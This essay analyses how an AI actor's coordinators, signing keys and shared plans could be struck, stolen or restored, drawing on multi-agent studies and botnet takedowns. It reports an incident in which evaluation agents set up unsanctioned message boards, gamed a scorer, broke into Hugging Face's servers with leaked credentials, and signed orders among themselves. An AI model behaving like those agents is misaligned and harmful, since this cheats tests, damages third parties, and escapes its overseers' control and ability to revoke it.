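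On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with estimates of 64 and 50 for two methods in which agents vote on one leader's answer. Jo and Park did not run the leader-based methods but assumed that the leaders would propose answers about a third of the way and halfway down the ranked list, which accounts for much of the gap. The delay results are more relevant to decapitation. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to agree however many agents were corrupt, while simulated leader-based systems took longer with each bad leader because they had to start another round.

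DecentLLMs replaces a leader that chooses between answers, but not one that divides up a job, because every worker tackles the same whole question. Running 500 copies this way would be wasteful if they had 500 different things to do.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRAMA*, kept the division of labour and gave each task an ordered list of backup agents. Each backup monitors a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the agent before it on the list and takes over the task if the signal stops. They tested this in a simulated household with teams of three to five agents. A team of four that lost a member partway took 57.2 steps on average to finish, compared with 50.2 for a team that kept all four and 60.0 for a team that had three throughout. DRAMA was the only one of six methods to finish after losing an agent, but the other five had no way to hand over unfinished tasks, so almost any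 handover method might have beaten them. The agents that dropped out were workers, and the part of the system that assigns tasks kept running.

### A corrupted coordinator is not an absent one

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that a member of a distributed system can crash, fall out of step with the others, or return corrupted results. Nearly all the tests with faulty leaders concern corrupted results. A destroyed coordinator, by contrast, produces no bad plans, and it is easy to notice that it has stopped responding.

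Experiments on messages between agents show this difference. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped or altered messages in more than 29,000 trials, using 100 tasks and three models from DeepSeek and Qwen. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76 percent of the failures gave no immediate warning, compared with 26 percent when the content had changed and none when the worker's final evidence never arrived. *OrchestraBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of arithmetic steps. When a tool visibly failed, the agent did the calculation itself and recovered in all 30 runs. It recovered from ambiguous instructions in 30 percent of runs, and never from three kinds of hidden fault, such as conflicting outputs. Even the visible fault was not always harmless, since recovery from the tool failure fell to 70 percent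 when the researchers presented the same kind of task as office work.

Zhou and colleagues also provide some evidence on isolation, Libicki's severed neck. In their supervised teams, one supervisor gives a worker its task, receives the evidence and makes the decision. Their "flat" teams have a planner, a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker in a line, and the worker also has a direct connection to the decision-maker. Under all the faults together, the flat teams completed 53 percent of tasks and the supervised ones 3.2 percent. Huang and colleagues found that leaders made teams more robust, but they tested leaders who still had several answers to compare, whereas the supervisor here depended on one message. When that message was lost on website-administration tasks, supervised teams completed none, while flat teams still succeeded in at least 94 percent of runs because the evidence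 reached the decision-maker through the other connection.

The second route helped only once the evidence existed. When the request to the worker went missing instead, no team of either kind finished on three of the five task sets. If these findings carry over to strikes, a coordinator is most needed before it has handed out the work. After that, the workers' results can still be useful if someone else can receive them.

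Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) come closer to testing removal in *PANDA*. They had teams with ten GPT-5.4-mini workers answer questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages, and crashed at least one agent during every question. Their own system, PANDA, finished every question whether it used a central coordinator, a chain or a fully connected team, while three existing systems finished none. With a central coordinator and full access to Wikipedia, PANDA's answers scored 72 out of 100 with crashes and 74 in a separate run without crashes.

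The existing systems scored zero mostly because they lack crash handling. If the loss of any agent is fatal, the test cannot show whether the coordinator matters more than a worker. Laws and Nita-Rotaru do not report separately on runs in which the coordinator crashed, so PANDA's perfect record does not prove that it can survive losing its coordinator. Other designs make no provision for that loss. The robots in *DynaHMRC* (2026), for example, elect a leader at the start of a task and never choose another.

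### Restarting from a checkpoint

Laws and Nita-Rotaru describe how a team could recover. The coordinator regularly sends another agent a checkpoint containing the plan, the finished subtasks and their results, and the subtasks still in progress. That agent watches the coordinator and, if it fails, starts a new one from the checkpoint. Agents detect failures by checking on each other at a regular interval. In the version Laws and Nita-Rotaru use, the expected detection time is about 1.58 times that interval, so checks every ten seconds would reveal a crash after about 16 seconds on average.

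Suppose the five-site actor works this way. The coordinator at site A saves a checkpoint to site B every five minutes, and a missile destroys A just before the next save is due. Site B takes 16 seconds to detect the loss and 14 to confirm it, start a replacement and load the checkpoint. The new coordinator is running after 30 seconds, but its information is five minutes old. If it needs another five minutes to redo its predecessor's decisions, the strike has cost about five and a half minutes of coordination. With *g* for the gap before the replacement runs and *a* for the age of the checkpoint,

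*R* ≈ *g* + *a*.

A strike at a random moment would find a checkpoint two and a half minutes old on average, and cost about three minutes.

Whether this matters depends on *T*, the time the situation allows. In a two-day search of captured files, five and a half minutes is less than 0.2 percent of the job. Copies that need new assignments every 30 seconds to fight off an intrusion would miss eleven rounds. In cases between these, saving more often can bring *R* below *T*. For example, an actor that can wait two minutes can tolerate the 30-second gap but not the old checkpoint. Saving every 30 seconds would reduce *R* to at most a minute.

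The replacement also has to handle work missing from its records. If the old coordinator was assigning 20 tasks a minute, up to 100 assignments are missing from the checkpoint, and the new one may hand them out again. Reading a file twice does no harm, but a second attempt to break into the same server might set off an alarm. Versions of the shared plan survive at B and C. If the copies record in the plan what they have started and finished, the new coordinator can avoid most of the duplicates and catch up in much less than five minutes.

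An attacker who can crash the coordinator repeatedly does more damage than the sum of the separate delays. If the coordinator crashes every five minutes, each replacement has only four and a half minutes to work and never reaches its next save. Every replacement then starts from the same old checkpoint, and coordination makes no lasting progress. If the coordinator saved every ten seconds, the attacker would have to crash it at least every 40 seconds to do the same.

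### Why the attacker must also hit the restart mechanism

A single strike on the coordinator therefore achieves very little against slow work unless it also prevents a restart. A restart requires a way to detect the failure, a usable checkpoint, and a machine with the weights on it. In the five-site actor, any site can run the replacement, so bombing every suitable machine means bombing all five sites, which destroys the whole force rather than just its coordinator.

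The other two requirements may be easier to attack. If the only checkpoint is at site B, destroying A and B together forces the new coordinator at C to plan from the beginning, with only the shared plan to help it. An intruder could also crash the coordinator and keep sending its heartbeat, so the monitoring software would detect no failure and start no replacement. If an engineer noticed three hours later that no new assignments were going out, *R* would be more than three hours instead of five and a half minutes. A monitor that also checks whether the coordinator is still assigning sensible work would make this second attack much harder.

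Restarting is also a poor remedy for a corrupted coordinator. Suppose an intruder takes control of it at noon and the officials find out at two o'clock. They can have a new coordinator running in 30 seconds, but every checkpoint since noon may contain the intruder's changes. If the actor keeps checkpoints for only an hour, it has none from before the intrusion. The officials must then have the work replanned and check what 500 copies did during those two hours. If the intruder had only crashed the coordinator at noon, the actor would have lost about five and a half minutes.

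## What does an attacker gain by destroying or stealing the signing key?

An actor can limit the damage from a corrupted coordinator by having its copies refuse important orders that lack a valid signature. An intruder who controls the coordinator can still hand out useless tasks, but cannot order 500 copies to shut down a network without the signing key. The key therefore becomes a target, because an attacker who steals it can give the copies important orders. If the attacker destroys it instead, the copies keep running, but nobody can give them important new orders.

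### How a signature works

A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a signing key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer gives to everyone who has to check orders. Software computes the signature from the order and the signing key, and each copy of the agent uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the order. The public key can only check signatures, so an attacker who reads it from a captured copy cannot sign anything.

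RSA, one of the oldest signing methods, works by raising numbers to powers and taking remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the signing key is 7, and the order is the number 5. The signer computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 14, as the signature. A copy checks the signature by computing 14³ = 2,744 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching the order. If an attacker changes the order to 6, the check still gives 5, so the copy rejects the order. This key is insecure because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the signing key. Real keys commonly replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

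A valid signature proves which key signed an order, but not when. An attacker who recorded last month's order to stop work could stop the copies by resending it, unless each order carries a serial number or expiry time that the copies check.

### A lost key and a stolen key

If a strike destroys the signing key, the copies can still verify old orders and carry on with anything that needs no new signature. If the officials must sign each renewal of the copies' authority, the copies will stop when the last renewal runs out, just as they would if both officials had died. The officials are alive and may still be able to send messages to the copies, but the copies will reject their orders. If an order to stop also needs a signature, the officials can do little to stop the copies except turn off the machines. Losing the key then counts as decapitation with respect to stopping the copies, unless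 the officials can replace it in time.

A thief copies the key and leaves the original in place, so both the thief and the owner can sign. The agent's copies may receive contradictory orders that are both valid. The owner may not notice the theft until the thief uses the key, which could be months later and at the worst time for the owner. The thief can order all the agent's copies to stop or set them to work on something else. Perhaps the most damaging order would be to trust only a different key from then on, which would lock the owner out.

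### Blocking the orders

The longest record of attempts to separate machines from a commander comes from botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control without the owners' knowledge. Security companies and police have often cut these computers off from the criminals without destroying or stealing the signing key.

Conficker, a botnet that appeared in late 2008, is an early example. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how each infected machine computed a fresh list of domain names every day and checked them for instructions. The malware's author could compute the same list and needed to register only a few of the names. The machines rejected any code without the right RSA signature, and presumably only the author had the signing key. As the Honeynet Project noted, the update system was an obvious target for defenders,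 but the signature check prevented them from sending their own code through it.

A group of companies and researchers therefore tried to register or block the domain names before the author could use them. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), early versions of the worm generated 250 names a day. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day, and nearly a million machines received it despite the blocking. The group then had less than three weeks to organise blocking in more than 100 countries. Its members thought their greatest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet, and their greatest failure was that millions of machines stayed infected.

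A column in Communications of the ACM is less favourable, counting between 5 and 5.5 million infected addresses in July 2009 and reporting that Conficker had been installing fake antivirus programs. The infected machines also kept searching for new victims without orders. Later versions could pass files directly to each other, so a new program from Conficker's author could spread from one infected machine to another. The signature made this possible because a machine could verify where a file came from even after it had passed through any number of untrusted machines. As long as the author had the key, the defenders had to keep blocking domain names every day, and a single signed file that got past them could spread.

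The machines infected with GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no central server and passed orders to each other. Sandee, Werner and Peterson report in *Gameover Zeus* that its operators controlled this network with a private RSA key. In 2014 American authorities obtained court orders to redirect the machines' requests for instructions to substitute servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Researchers estimated that the network had between 500,000 and a million computers. About six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all the active machines were communicating only with a substitute server. The number of infected machines had fallen by 31 percent,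 so more than two thirds were still infected but no longer under the operators' control.

### Signed orders that never arrive

In August 2026 defenders used a related method on Sality, a botnet that had run since 2003. At its peak Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), though only about 15,000 were left by the time of the operation. CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the operation, explains how it worked in *Peer Pressure* (2026).

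Every Sality machine carried a public key to verify the programs it received, but it did not check the identity of its neighbours, the other infected machines that relayed files to it. It kept a list of them and tested every 40 minutes whether they still answered. Any computer reachable from the internet that gave the right replies could join the list. CrowdStrike used this maintenance routine to make the machines replace their real neighbours with computers that CrowdStrike ran. Once a machine's list contained only those computers, the operator could still sign orders, but they would not reach the machine. At the same time, police took down the web addresses from which the machines might still have downloaded programs.

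The strike didn't remove anything already on the machines. CrowdStrike warns that the malware Sality had installed, including a program that diverts cryptocurrency payments, stays active until somebody deletes it. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that no one was arrested and that the operator may try to rebuild.

An AI actor could have the same weakness if its copies check signatures on important orders but accept routine messages from anyone. An attacker could isolate the copies by filling their contact lists with false addresses, even while the key stayed safe at its five sites. Signing routine messages too, including the regular signals that a part is still running, would make this much harder. A copy could also treat a long silence as a sign of isolation and try another route.

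An attacker has more to cut when a network has more command channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet with four, one of which stored server addresses in the public records of the Solana cryptocurrency, where nobody can delete them. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut all four together on 26 May 2026, according to Plushcap's summary, *Disrupting Glassworm*. Cutting one at a time would presumably have let the operators send new instructions through the others.

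### Using the command system to remove the machines

Police did more damage to two other botnets by taking over their command systems. One was Emotet, which spread through email and installed other criminals' malware for a fee. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced on 27 January 2021 that investigators had taken control of its infrastructure. According to Riehle's *EMOTET Disrupted*, they did so from the inside and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, describes how German police then used the system to send out a module that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. CPO Magazine puts the number of cleaned computers at over a million.

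The FBI did much the same to Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department said investigators had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, but this figure comes from the criminals' own records for July 2019 to August 2023, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). Far fewer were infected at any one time, and Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the operation removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines.

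Neither account depends on police having stolen a signing key, but someone who stole an AI actor's key could aim for the same outcome. Ordering all 500 copies to delete their weights and shut down would do far more lasting damage than blocking their orders, and the attacker would not need to find each copy. Blocking Conficker's orders left millions of machines infected, while the machines infected with Emotet removed the malware themselves.

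Emotet returned almost ten months after its seizure, as The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported in November 2021. Police had arrested two people, but whoever was left evidently still had the software. They rebuilt the network through another botnet, TrickBot, which installed Emotet on machines it already controlled. Qakbot also reappeared in a small phishing campaign in December 2023, less than four months after its takedown. For an AI actor, the equivalent would be a set of weights stored somewhere the attacker did not reach and a data centre operator willing to run them.

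### How long a takedown lasts

*Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) measured three takedowns by counting how often customers of a large North American internet provider looked up the botnets' domain names. It compared lookups of the names each takedown targeted with lookups of other suspicious names that led to the same servers. Microsoft's takedown of 3322.org, a Chinese service whose names many botnets used, missed most of the traffic. Names linked to known malware received about 14 times as many daily lookups as the names Microsoft had redirected. Lookups only roughly indicate the number of infected machines, and some of the suspicious names may have been harmless, but these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

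The takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet, went much better by this measure. Lookups of the targeted names stopped on the day of the takedown, and the malware-linked names had received slightly fewer lookups than the targeted ones. But the malware could also receive orders from other infected machines, and Nadji and colleagues suspect this helped it return. When companies took down a later version, Kelihos.B, a very similar network replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* says the criminals made the botnet more robust each time they rebuilt it, until American authorities neutralised the fifth generation in April 2017.

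Nadji and colleagues also tested how 45 live botnets would react to a takedown. They ran samples of the malware in a laboratory and faked the loss of its servers, for example by answering that the domain names no longer existed. They then ran each sample for twice as long. If it kept trying new addresses, it probably had an open-ended backup, such as a way to generate names or find other infected machines. Three of the botnets had one, 17 had a fixed list of spare names, and 25 had no backup. The researchers concluded that blocking domain names would probably disable 42 of the 45, though botnet operators have had more than a decade to improve their designs since.

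An attacker who obtained one of an AI actor's copies and the software around it could test the actor in the same way. In a laboratory, the attacker could cut the copy off from its coordinator and its key and see whether it waits, carries on or looks for another commander. This would supply some of what the players in Libicki's war game lacked, although a capable model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

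Other reported recovery times vary widely. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware delivery networks, cites research in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that LockBit, a ransomware gang, resurfaced one week after a coordinated police operation, and that many routers infected with the VPNFilter malware were still compromised two years after its disruption. Police struck StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*) and again in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The November operation seized 235 servers belonging to StealC and two other networks (Abdullahi, 2026, *Europol Takes Down Three Malware Networks, Uncovers 6.4 Million Stolen Credentials*). StealC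 had probably recovered between the two operations, unless the first had missed part of it.

These recoveries make takedowns look rather futile as policing, but they would matter less in a war. A criminal who loses control for a week loses a week's income, but if an AI actor cannot receive a valid order for a week while its opponent attacks, the war may be over before *R* has passed. By the test *R* > *T*, several takedowns that police regard as temporary would have been successful decapitations.

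### Splitting the key

If the owner keeps the signing key in one place, an attacker needs to reach only that place to destroy or steal it. The owner can instead use a threshold key, which is split into *n* shares, any *k* of which suffice. Suppose the secret is 7 and *k* is 2. In the standard method, the owner picks a random line that equals 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each site one point on it. Sites A to E get the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Any two sites can work out the line and find the 7, but one point is consistent with every possible secret. For *k* = 3, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders, so that a share reveals nothing about the secret, not even its rough size.

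To block all signing, an attacker must leave fewer than *k* shares, which means destroying

*n* − *k* + 1

of them. To forge an order, the attacker must steal *k*. For five shares this gives:

| Scheme | Shares to destroy to block signing | Shares to steal to forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 4 |

The number of shares an attacker must steal to forge a signature and the number they must destroy to block signing always add up to *n* + 1. With five shares, the owner can therefore make forgery harder only by making blocking easier, which is the always/never dilemma. Adding shares lets the owner make both harder, since a 5-of-9 key takes five thefts to forge a signature or five losses to block signing, but the owner then has nine places to guard. In the five-site example, the missile that destroyed site A did little harm to the 3-of-5 key. To block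 signing, the attacker would also have to destroy two more sites or cut their cables, which would work only while the cables stayed cut.

An owner can also use different keys for different orders. An order to attack an opponent's network might require a 4-of-5 key, while an order to stop might require only a 2-of-5 key. The officials could then still stop the copies after losing three sites. But an attacker who stole two shares of the stop key could also stop the copies, so the owner has to decide whether that would be worse than being unable to stop them.

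The arithmetic holds only if each share takes a separate effort to steal. If one administrator's password opens all five machines, then stealing that password is enough. The sites must also sign without assembling the whole key on one computer, where an intruder could take it after a single signing. They can do this by each computing part of the signature and sending only that part. Destroyed shares are obvious, but a patient thief might steal shares unnoticed over several months, taking one in March and another in June. The owner can counter this by regularly drawing a new random line through the same secret, for example *y* = 7 + 5*x*, and replacing every share. A March share and a June share then lie on different lines and cannot be combined to recover the secret.

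### Replacing a key

If the owner discovers a theft, the copies must stop trusting the old key (revocation) and start trusting a new one. If the key was only destroyed, they just need to start trusting a new one. Either way, the copies need some reason to believe that the new public key is genuine, because an attacker could also send them one. The old key can't sign the new one if it has been destroyed, and its signature proves little if a thief has it. The owner therefore needs a recovery key whose public half the copies already have, or people who can install the new key at each site by hand.

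The replacement time *R* also includes getting every copy to accept the new key, which was close to impossible for Sality. Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and CrowdStrike explains that an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. The operator ended up with two networks that had different keys and could not communicate with each other. An AI actor that could give its new key to only some of its copies might split in the same way.

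The internet's root key is guarded far more carefully. When somebody types a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up where to find the site. Signatures protect these lookups, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Under the scheme ICANN set up in 2010, each site has seven outside volunteers, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the devices there. Another seven people hold pieces of the key to an encrypted backup, and any five of them can unlock it. By the formula, an attacker who had already disabled both sites would have to stop three of these seven to prevent recovery from the backup. An attacker who wanted to rebuild the root key in secret would need five pieces and the backup itself.

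Replacing the root key, rather than recovering it, is very slow. ICANN generated a new one in October 2016 and planned to switch to it a year later, but delayed the switch until October 2018 because too many resolvers seemed not to have it yet. Part of the slowness is deliberate. A resolver that updates automatically waits 30 days after first seeing a new key signed by the old one before trusting it, which gives the rightful owner time to notice a thief's key and revoke the stolen one. An AI actor could use the same delay, but 30 days would be too long if it may have to change keys during an attack. A ten-minute delay would let it recover quickly, but would also let a thief install a new key if nobody noticed within ten minutes.

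### The recovery procedure as another head

Whoever controls the recovery procedure can replace the signing key and so install a new commander. An attacker can therefore steal the means of replacing the key instead, which the owner rarely uses and may watch less closely. If the five-site actor has a 3-of-5 signing key but one official keeps a complete recovery key in a safe, an attacker needs only one theft to forge orders instead of three.

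If the recovery key has its own *n*′ shares, of which *k*′ suffice, and no place holds shares of both, the attacker can forge orders by stealing the smaller of *k* and *k*′. To block all orders for good, the attacker must destroy

(*n* − *k* + 1) + (*n*′ − *k*′ + 1)

shares. With a 3-of-5 signing key and a 5-of-7 recovery key, that is three thefts to forge and six losses to block. Recovery has made blocking twice as hard without making forgery any easier, but only because the recovery key needs at least as many shares as the signing key.

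An attacker can exploit even a well-protected procedure by faking evidence that the key was stolen. The officials might then revoke a good key, leaving the copies without valid orders until the new one arrives. An owner could protect the recovery key with another recovery key, but this has to end somewhere, usually with people who can walk into a building and reinstall the software.

### Agents that hold their own keys

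An agent, like a person, can hold a signing key, and some of OpenAI's agents began signing their orders during an incident in July 2026. Secure hardware makes such keys harder to steal. A secure chip can generate a key, keep it inside and return only signatures. Some processors can also run a whole program in a protected area, shielded from the machine's operator. The hardware can then sign a statement identifying the program, so others can check it before trusting the program's key. If the program never releases the key, even the people who set up the program do not know the key.

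Keeping the key in a chip protects it much better against copying than against misuse. An intruder who controls the agent can ask the chip to sign forged orders without taking the key. A cleverly worded message might also persuade the agent to sign something it should not, without any intrusion. The owner can end these attacks by shutting the intruder out or correcting the agent, but a stolen key works until every copy of the agent stops trusting it. Keys can also be stolen from protected hardware. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel server processors by tapping the lines between processor and memory. They needed physical access to the machine, which a hostile data centre would have.

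Secure hardware also makes a destroyed key harder to recover. If a missile destroys the chip, the key is lost unless the agent has exported a backup, which then needs protecting too. Suppose the coordinator at site A signed its assignments with a key that never left its chip. Site B can have a replacement running after 30 seconds, but its chip has a different key, so the other copies will reject its assignments until somebody they already trust vouches for it. If that takes one of the officials 20 minutes, *R* rises from about five and a half minutes to more than 25. The owner could avoid the delay by registering B's key in advance, but then anyone who took over site B could also issue valid assignments.

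Whether the officials can stop an agent themselves depends on who controls the list of trusted keys. If the officials control it, they can remove the agent's key and the other copies will stop obeying that agent. If the agents manage the list themselves with keys that no person holds, killing the officials does not interrupt the agents' orders, and the officials cannot revoke those orders either. To stop the agents, the officials would have to cut off the power or the network connection, as an enemy would.

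## Can a shared plan or memory be the head?

Copies of an agent can work together without anyone giving orders if they all read and write the same store of tasks and findings. Such a group may have no commander to kill and no signing key to steal, so an attacker would have to attack the store or its contents. The largest known example is a group of about 1,200 AI agents that formed without permission inside OpenAI in July 2026. More than half of them took part in an attack on another company's servers.

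### Coordination without a commander

Suppose the five-site actor has no coordinator. Its shared plan is a list of tasks, each marked open, taken or finished. An idle copy reads the list, takes the most urgent open task, and writes its name and the time beside it. When it finishes, it writes down what it found, adds any new tasks that follow from the result, and goes back to the list. No copy tells another what to do, but each one changes what the others read next. Termites build mounds in a similar way, each responding to what the others have built, and biologists call this stigmergy.

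The list also allows work to continue after copies are lost. Suppose a copy has to renew its claim on a task every 15 minutes, or the task becomes open again. If a missile destroys site A and its 100 copies, their tasks become open within 15 minutes on the versions of the list at B and C. The other 400 copies then pick them up, without anyone having to notice the missile, choose a successor or reassign the work.

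A list is much less useful for settling disagreements. If one copy marks a server as a target and another notes that it belongs to a hospital, the list holds both entries, and a copy that reads only the first may attack the server. A store also works only if copies write to it. Somebody also has to decide the overall goal, although the July agents changed even that among themselves.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

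OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret code, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

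*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying messages from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

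The group had no top-level agent, though soon after the news broke, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported the natural question of whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking. The group's members came from separate runs and mostly had different tasks, and no human directed them. OpenAI could have stopped them all at any time. Its on-call staff had looked into similar activity on 27 June and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The company has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run.

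### The board that came back

The first message board grew out of notes. On 12 May an agent in training left a note on an internal service that many agents shared, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. According to OpenAI, such notes usually began as a kind of external memory. Other agents found them, realised that they were not alone, and started using the same place to communicate.

On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service out. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its evaluations, and on 6 July switched to a fresh version of the service, unintentionally erasing the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, and they let the evaluations resume on 7 July.

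By 5 p.m. UTC on 8 July, agents had started a new board. About five hours later, another agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, founded a second one without knowing about the first. It had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours after that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and the second board soon became the main one. The founder apparently never understood what it had started. When it saw the messages, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

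The wipe therefore deleted the whole store, and the agents had another one about 20 hours after the first of the new runs began. They quickly had a new place to write, but this is little evidence of how fast a group could replace a lost plan, because the agents of 8 July were new copies with new runs and were not trying to resume earlier agents' work.

OpenAI deleted the board, but a tendency to make boards may also have survived in the model's weights. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was trained while agents were using the earlier boards. Training also rewarded agents in some cases for using improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to think of the idea again.

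### How the agents divided the work

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board. Most of the agents were trying to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, so fooling the scorer became the group's common project.

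About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted its notes in a file. The successor began dividing the work among hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from around 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures understate its reach, because agents passed work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received a task that could be traced back to the successor.

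The handover shows that a leading role could move from one agent to another through a file of notes, but not what would have happened if the founder had vanished before writing them. The founder was still running later that day, and it had time to prepare the file and answer questions. An agent removed by a strike would not have that time.

A smaller episode comes closer to a sudden loss. One team depended on a shared file that they had agreed only its owner could change. The file disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate had its own version and tested it, but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its version when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and accepted the change. The owner was replaceable, but only because a teammate had its own version of the file and the team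 had a precedent to follow.

The agents had several conventions of this kind. A message marked HOLD asked others to wait, and VETO blocked a proposal. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. In other cases the conventions failed. An agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, far too little time for any of them to do so. Another complained on the board that a teammate was ignoring its requests to pause.

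By 10 July the store had also become so crowded with messages that agents had trouble reading through them, much like a coordinator with too many reports. One agent created a personal mailbox and asked others to write to it there. An agent had tried this about five hours earlier, but nobody had used its mailbox. This time, agents noticed each other's mailboxes and copied them. The change needed no approval, though it took most of a day to catch on.

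Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents using the board while trying to avoid contributing to it. Many posted findings that could not help with their own tasks, and some ended their runs early to send the others information about the scorer. This may be partly because nearly all of them were copies of one model trained to collaborate. Copies with different owners might share less.

### The attack and the loss of its coordinators

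Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use, and the agents hoped that its systems held information about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, and the total reached about 700. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind by OpenAI's models that the company has identified.

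Most of these agents don't seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check the labels closely, but the gap is large. A single discovery on the board redirected the group in a few hours, without an order from any coordinator.

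Coordinators became more important once the attack was under way, when several agents began assigning others to parts of it. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. The AI analysis had ranked eleven agents as the attack's leading coordinators, and all eleven were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

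This is the closest thing in the incident to a decapitation strike, although nobody was attempting one. The loss of its leaders may not be why the attack collapsed, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment. If half of a group disappears, its messages should fall by about half even if none of the missing members was coordinating anything. The agents had also found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer, so some may have given up. The number of messages per remaining agent would be better evidence than the total, but a drop in that number could still mean either that the agents lacked direction or that they had given up.

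The attack also continued without the eleven. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents took more credentials from Hugging Face on the afternoon of 12 July and downloaded its private source code shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass exit. The remaining agents still had the board and everything the missing agents had posted there. This suggests that the attack did not need the coordinators as a head to continue, at least for a day, although it may have needed them to keep hundreds of agents working on it at once. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out later on 13 July.

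### A new coordinator and a later wave

By the morning of 13 July another agent, CDA23, was coordinating a renewed effort to break into OpenAI's internal service. Around 7 a.m. an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off something unintended. About half an hour later CDA23 published a public key and began signing its messages. By 10 a.m. 19 agents had published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature proved that a message came from the agent that had first claimed a name, but nothing proved that this agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

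The agents seem to have waited for authorisation even though nobody was entitled to give it. OpenAI records that at 3:06 a.m. they had an attack on the service ready but were waiting for a signal from other agents. They carried it out at 8:46 a.m., after CDA23 had begun signing. The delay may have had other causes, but if they were waiting for a signal, an opponent who could block messages on the board might have delayed the attack further without stopping any agent.

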